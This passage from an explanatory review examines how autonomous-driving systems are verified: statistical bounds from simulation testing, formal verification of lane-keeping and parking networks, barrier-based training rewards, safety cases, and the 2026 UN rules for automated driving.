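then with confidence 1 − η, the prediction error exceeds λ for at most a share ε of all combinations. With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, K is 1,582. When a scenario passes, the claim is that Interfuser keeps its distance in at least 99% of combinations, with 99.9% confidence. (The program makes up to six attempts on each range, so a cautious reader would lower that to 99.4%.)

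The proof in step 5 is about f, and the claim about the car remains statistical. A tester could reach the same 1% bound without training f, by doing 688 random runs and finding no violation. f is useful because it shows where in the range the distances become small. In one emergency-braking case λ was 8.21 m, so f had to predict at least 8.41 m everywhere to pass. Splitting the range by the height of the sun reduced λ to 1.32 m in one part.

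Li, Qin and colleagues examined nine cases. Five passed, either by the steps above or by a weaker test that requires only that no sampled run violates the limit. Two of these involved emergency braking, two involved the car following a pedestrian, and one involved a pedestrian crossing. The program found violations in the other four. As a check, they ran a genetic algorithm, which builds new test cases from the most dangerous earlier ones, for up to 14 days on each of the four braking and following cases. It found six violations in 3,150 runs of one case, which had passed only the weaker test, and none in the other three.

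Large values of λ also helped the researchers find runs where Interfuser stopped in the middle of the road, either for a red light that was still far away or for one that did not exist. A search for collisions would probably have missed these faults, because a stationary car usually keeps its distance from other objects.

A 1% bound is still weak for a car. Suppose a car meets a suddenly braking vehicle once every 1,000 miles. The bound would then allow ten violations per million miles from this scenario alone, while human drivers in the IIHS comparison had about four police-reportable crashes of all kinds per million miles. Reducing ε to 0.01% would take about 158,000 runs, or 257 days of simulation at 2.34 minutes a run. In the braking cases, the vehicle ahead travelled at only 2 to 2.5 m/s, a slow jogging pace. The sampling also treated all combinations as equally likely, which they are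 not on a road.

### Keeping the lane

For lane keeping, the proof relies on a perception contract, and the evidence that a camera network meets it comes from labelled images.

Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, tried to prove that if no pixel in a network's input image changes by more than ε, neither coordinate of its output changes by more than δ. The network has 234,136 parameters and was trained to find the centre of a track in greyscale images of 112 × 112 pixels. The training set was 385 photographs of a LEGO road, taken from a small robot car.

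Most of the verification tools failed. One leading verifier would have needed modification because it was designed for networks that output labels instead of coordinates. Of four others, two did not support the network's layers, one stopped with an error and one returned "unknown". Another tool calculated bounds. For ε = 0.001, it placed the horizontal position of the centre between pixels 9 and 107. For ε = 0.01, the bounds covered the whole image.

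If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level. Bukhari and colleagues take the wide bounds as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but the bounds may instead be loose. The team trained a second network with the robustness requirement as an extra term in the loss. It did better on adversarial examples, but its bounds were no tighter.

The available safety proof for lane keeping depends on an error bound that has not been proved. Attacks such as UniAda provide examples of steering errors.

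### Fixed obstacles and parking

The reachability tools in the ARCH competition can prove that a small neural controller avoids a fixed obstacle for a few seconds, provided that the controller receives exact positions.

In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues studied a network that parks a simulated Audi successfully in 96% of attempts. Its inputs are 61 lidar distances and some signals from the car, each over the last five time steps, and its outputs are throttle, brake, steering and reverse. They used Marabou, a program that searches a given range of inputs for one that produces a given output, and proves it if none exists.

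The verification used three scenes from successful runs, each with parked vehicles close to the car, and two dangerous commands per scene. One such command was nearly full throttle with a sharp left turn towards a neighbouring vehicle. Marabou confirmed that the network gave none of the six commands.

This result is much weaker than the term "formal verification" suggests. Each query used only the exact recorded readings, and a network has one output for each input, so running the network once on each scene would have given the same answer. A useful proof would cover every set of readings within some distance of the recorded one, which Bellotti and colleagues leave to future work. The list of dangerous commands is also incomplete. When a vehicle is behind the car, the two checks exclude reversing with the throttle between 0.05 and 0.5 or above 0.75, so a network that reversed at 0.6 would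 have passed both.

In the noise tests, the researchers randomly altered the lidar readings 1,000 times at each noise level and counted how often the network gave a dangerous command. In one test the network commanded the sharp left turn in 11% of cases, which implies a true rate of about 9 to 13% for that scene and noise level. At high noise levels the car often stayed still instead, which is usually harmless in a car park. A verifier checked each case, but the rate is still an estimate from random samples.

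### Overtaking, merging and junctions

In the overtaking test by Xiao and colleagues, the safety proof from the barrier assumed that both vehicles' positions were known exactly. At a junction, several cars restrict each other's movements, so a safety filter has to solve for all of them together at every step, which can take too long.

Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, therefore use the barrier during training instead. They train the cars by reinforcement learning. For each command the program calculates ψ, which is positive if the command satisfies the barrier condition and negative if it does not. The reward is

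r = −min(max(−ψ/ψ₀, 0), 1),

so a safe command costs nothing, and the penalty grows in proportion to the violation until it reaches 1 at a violation of ψ₀. With ψ₀ = 0.2, a ψ of −0.05 costs 0.25. The program calculates such penalties for the other vehicles and for the left and right road edges, averages them, and adds a reward for progress.

At a simulated four-way junction, they compared this with two common reward designs, one that penalises short distances and one that penalises a short time to collision. The test score adds a point each time a car leaves the junction by its intended exit and subtracts one for each collision, with a small penalty for discomfort. "Filter correction" measures how much a safety filter would have changed the commands.

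| Reward based on | Mean score, all settings | Best score | Filter correction, best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition | 7.2 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The barrier reward is easier to tune than the time-to-collision reward because it has one safety setting instead of two and none of the tested values gave a negative score. With good settings, it scores only 0.8 points higher in a 60-second test.

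The program calculated the filter's corrections but let the cars carry out the original commands. Nothing kept the cars inside the safe set, so the result is not a safety proof. Xu and Alrifaee also do not report collisions separately. A score of 8.5 could mean nine successful exits and no collisions, or twelve successful exits and three collisions, with half a point lost to discomfort in both cases.

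The simulated cars are scale models with a top speed of 1 m/s and braking of 5 m/s², so they can stop in 10 cm. They receive each other's positions and speeds by radio, so they don't have to perceive each other, and they all learned by the same method. The evidence is even weaker for a human driver who cuts in. QuantiVA found violations in both of its cut-in cases, so its results there support only a list of failures.

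### Pedestrians

A proof that a car will not hit a pedestrian must assume a limit on how far the pedestrian can move before the car stops. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety shows how to include such limits. But pedestrians can change direction much faster than cars, so a limit wide enough to cover a running child makes the car drive very slowly near any pavement.

QuantiVA's two crossing cases show how much a statistical claim depends on the range of behaviour tested. When pedestrians walked at 1 to 2 m/s, no sampled run violated the 0.2 m limit, which supports the 1% bound. In the other case, at a different junction, pedestrians moved at 2 to 3 m/s and 735 of 2,933 runs violated the limit. This 25% is not a failure rate because the program chose some of the runs for being likely to fail.

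Violations in this second case were more common in clear weather than in fog. Li, Qin and colleagues suggest that Interfuser drives more cautiously when visibility is poor. Testing mainly in bad weather would have missed the more dangerous conditions.

### Signs, objects and the whole car

For sign and object recognition, the only available proofs certify that a network's output will not change if the input is perturbed by less than a certain amount. That amount is usually too small to cover fog, snow on a sign or an unfamiliar type of vehicle. For those conditions, developers have error rates on labelled images and lists of successful attacks.

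Only sampling, in simulation or on the road, can estimate the collision rate of the whole car. Simulation estimates assume that the traffic model is realistic. Road records from fleets such as Waymo's describe past software in the places where the cars drove.

A proof has to cover every possible state, so it works best when a few numbers describe the situation and physics limits how quickly they can change. Proofs are therefore better suited to properties that depend on the distance between two cars and their speeds than to those that depend on camera images or the movements of a crowd of pedestrians. Newcomb and Ochoa found the same limits in their review of 46 studies, including persistent difficulty scaling to large models and a lack of real-world validation.

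An adversarial search needs something specific to vary, such as one image or scenario, so it finds individual failures but doesn't give a failure rate. Sampling gives a failure rate for the whole car but cannot rule out a failure in any particular situation.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Developers bring these results together in a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Suppose the main claim is that the ego car rarely hits the vehicle ahead. With a safety filter and the two-car theorem, such a crash requires at least one of these failures:

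- the measured gap or speed is wrong by more than the filter allows;
- the brakes deliver less than the assumed deceleration;
- another driver brakes harder than the assumed limit, or cuts in too closely;
- the software fails to run the filter correctly and on time.

The crash rate is therefore no higher than the sum of the four failure rates, even if the failures are correlated. If tests show that each failure happens less than once in ten million miles, the car hits the vehicle ahead less than four times in ten million miles. The proof divides one question about the whole car into four, which separate teams can investigate with different methods.

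If each of the four limits holds with 95% confidence, the confidence that all four hold may be as low as 80%. To have 95% confidence that all four hold, the developer needs 98.75% confidence in each, which raises the failure-free distance required for each from 30 million to about 44 million miles.

Certified robustness does not fit into this sum because a certificate for an image is not a probability. Getting a probability requires measuring how often the camera's images fall within the certified distance of a correctly labelled one. Adversarial tests are used to challenge the argument. A single crash without any of the four failures would show that the list is incomplete, but a search that finds no such crash does not provide a probability to add to the sum.

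The argument also covers only the hazards its writers thought of, which may not include passing a stopped school bus.

### Standards and the United Nations rules

Three industry standards guide this work, and none of them requires formal proof. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera system misses a pedestrian in fog. Developers who follow it are expected to identify the conditions that cause such errors and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600, first published in 2020, lists what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address and leaves the choice of methods to the developer. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles, including their training data.

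Governments have now adopted a similar approach. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the rules are built around a safety case and a safety management system, which is the manufacturer's set of procedures for controlling risk throughout the vehicle's life.

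The manufacturer has to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is stricter than the human average used in most fleet comparisons, and harder to measure because nobody records the crash rate of careful drivers separately. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a commentary on the drafts, the manufacturer demonstrates safety with claims, arguments and evidence instead of fixed test procedures.

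The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, says that authorities would judge whether the simulations are credible and could demand audits or further tests. A late amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. A manufacturer using a result like QuantiVA's would then have to state where the simulator differs from a real road. After approval, manufacturers must monitor and report how their cars perform in traffic, and the cars must record safety-relevant data.

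None of these accounts mentions a requirement for formal proof. A manufacturer could presumably submit a proof as evidence for a claim about following distance, but would still need tests to support the proof's assumptions. The definitions are also still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* records a May 2026 meeting where experts considered adding animals to the definition of "other road user", and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

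The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the rules exist in two versions under separate treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada do not belong to that agreement. They voted for the same rules under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

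In the same report, the secretary of the working party behind the rules expects them to take effect in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after adoption, but the January date is more credible because it comes from a named official. A guide to interpreting the rules was still a draft in mid-2026, and a revision was expected for a September meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

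National rules may be more specific. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is drafting mandatory standards with more detailed technical requirements. They will cover Level 3 systems, which may ask a human to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no human driver within set conditions. In the United States, NHTSA began work on voluntary guidance on 31 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance may include a chapter on the safety case, and the public can comment until 31 July 2027.
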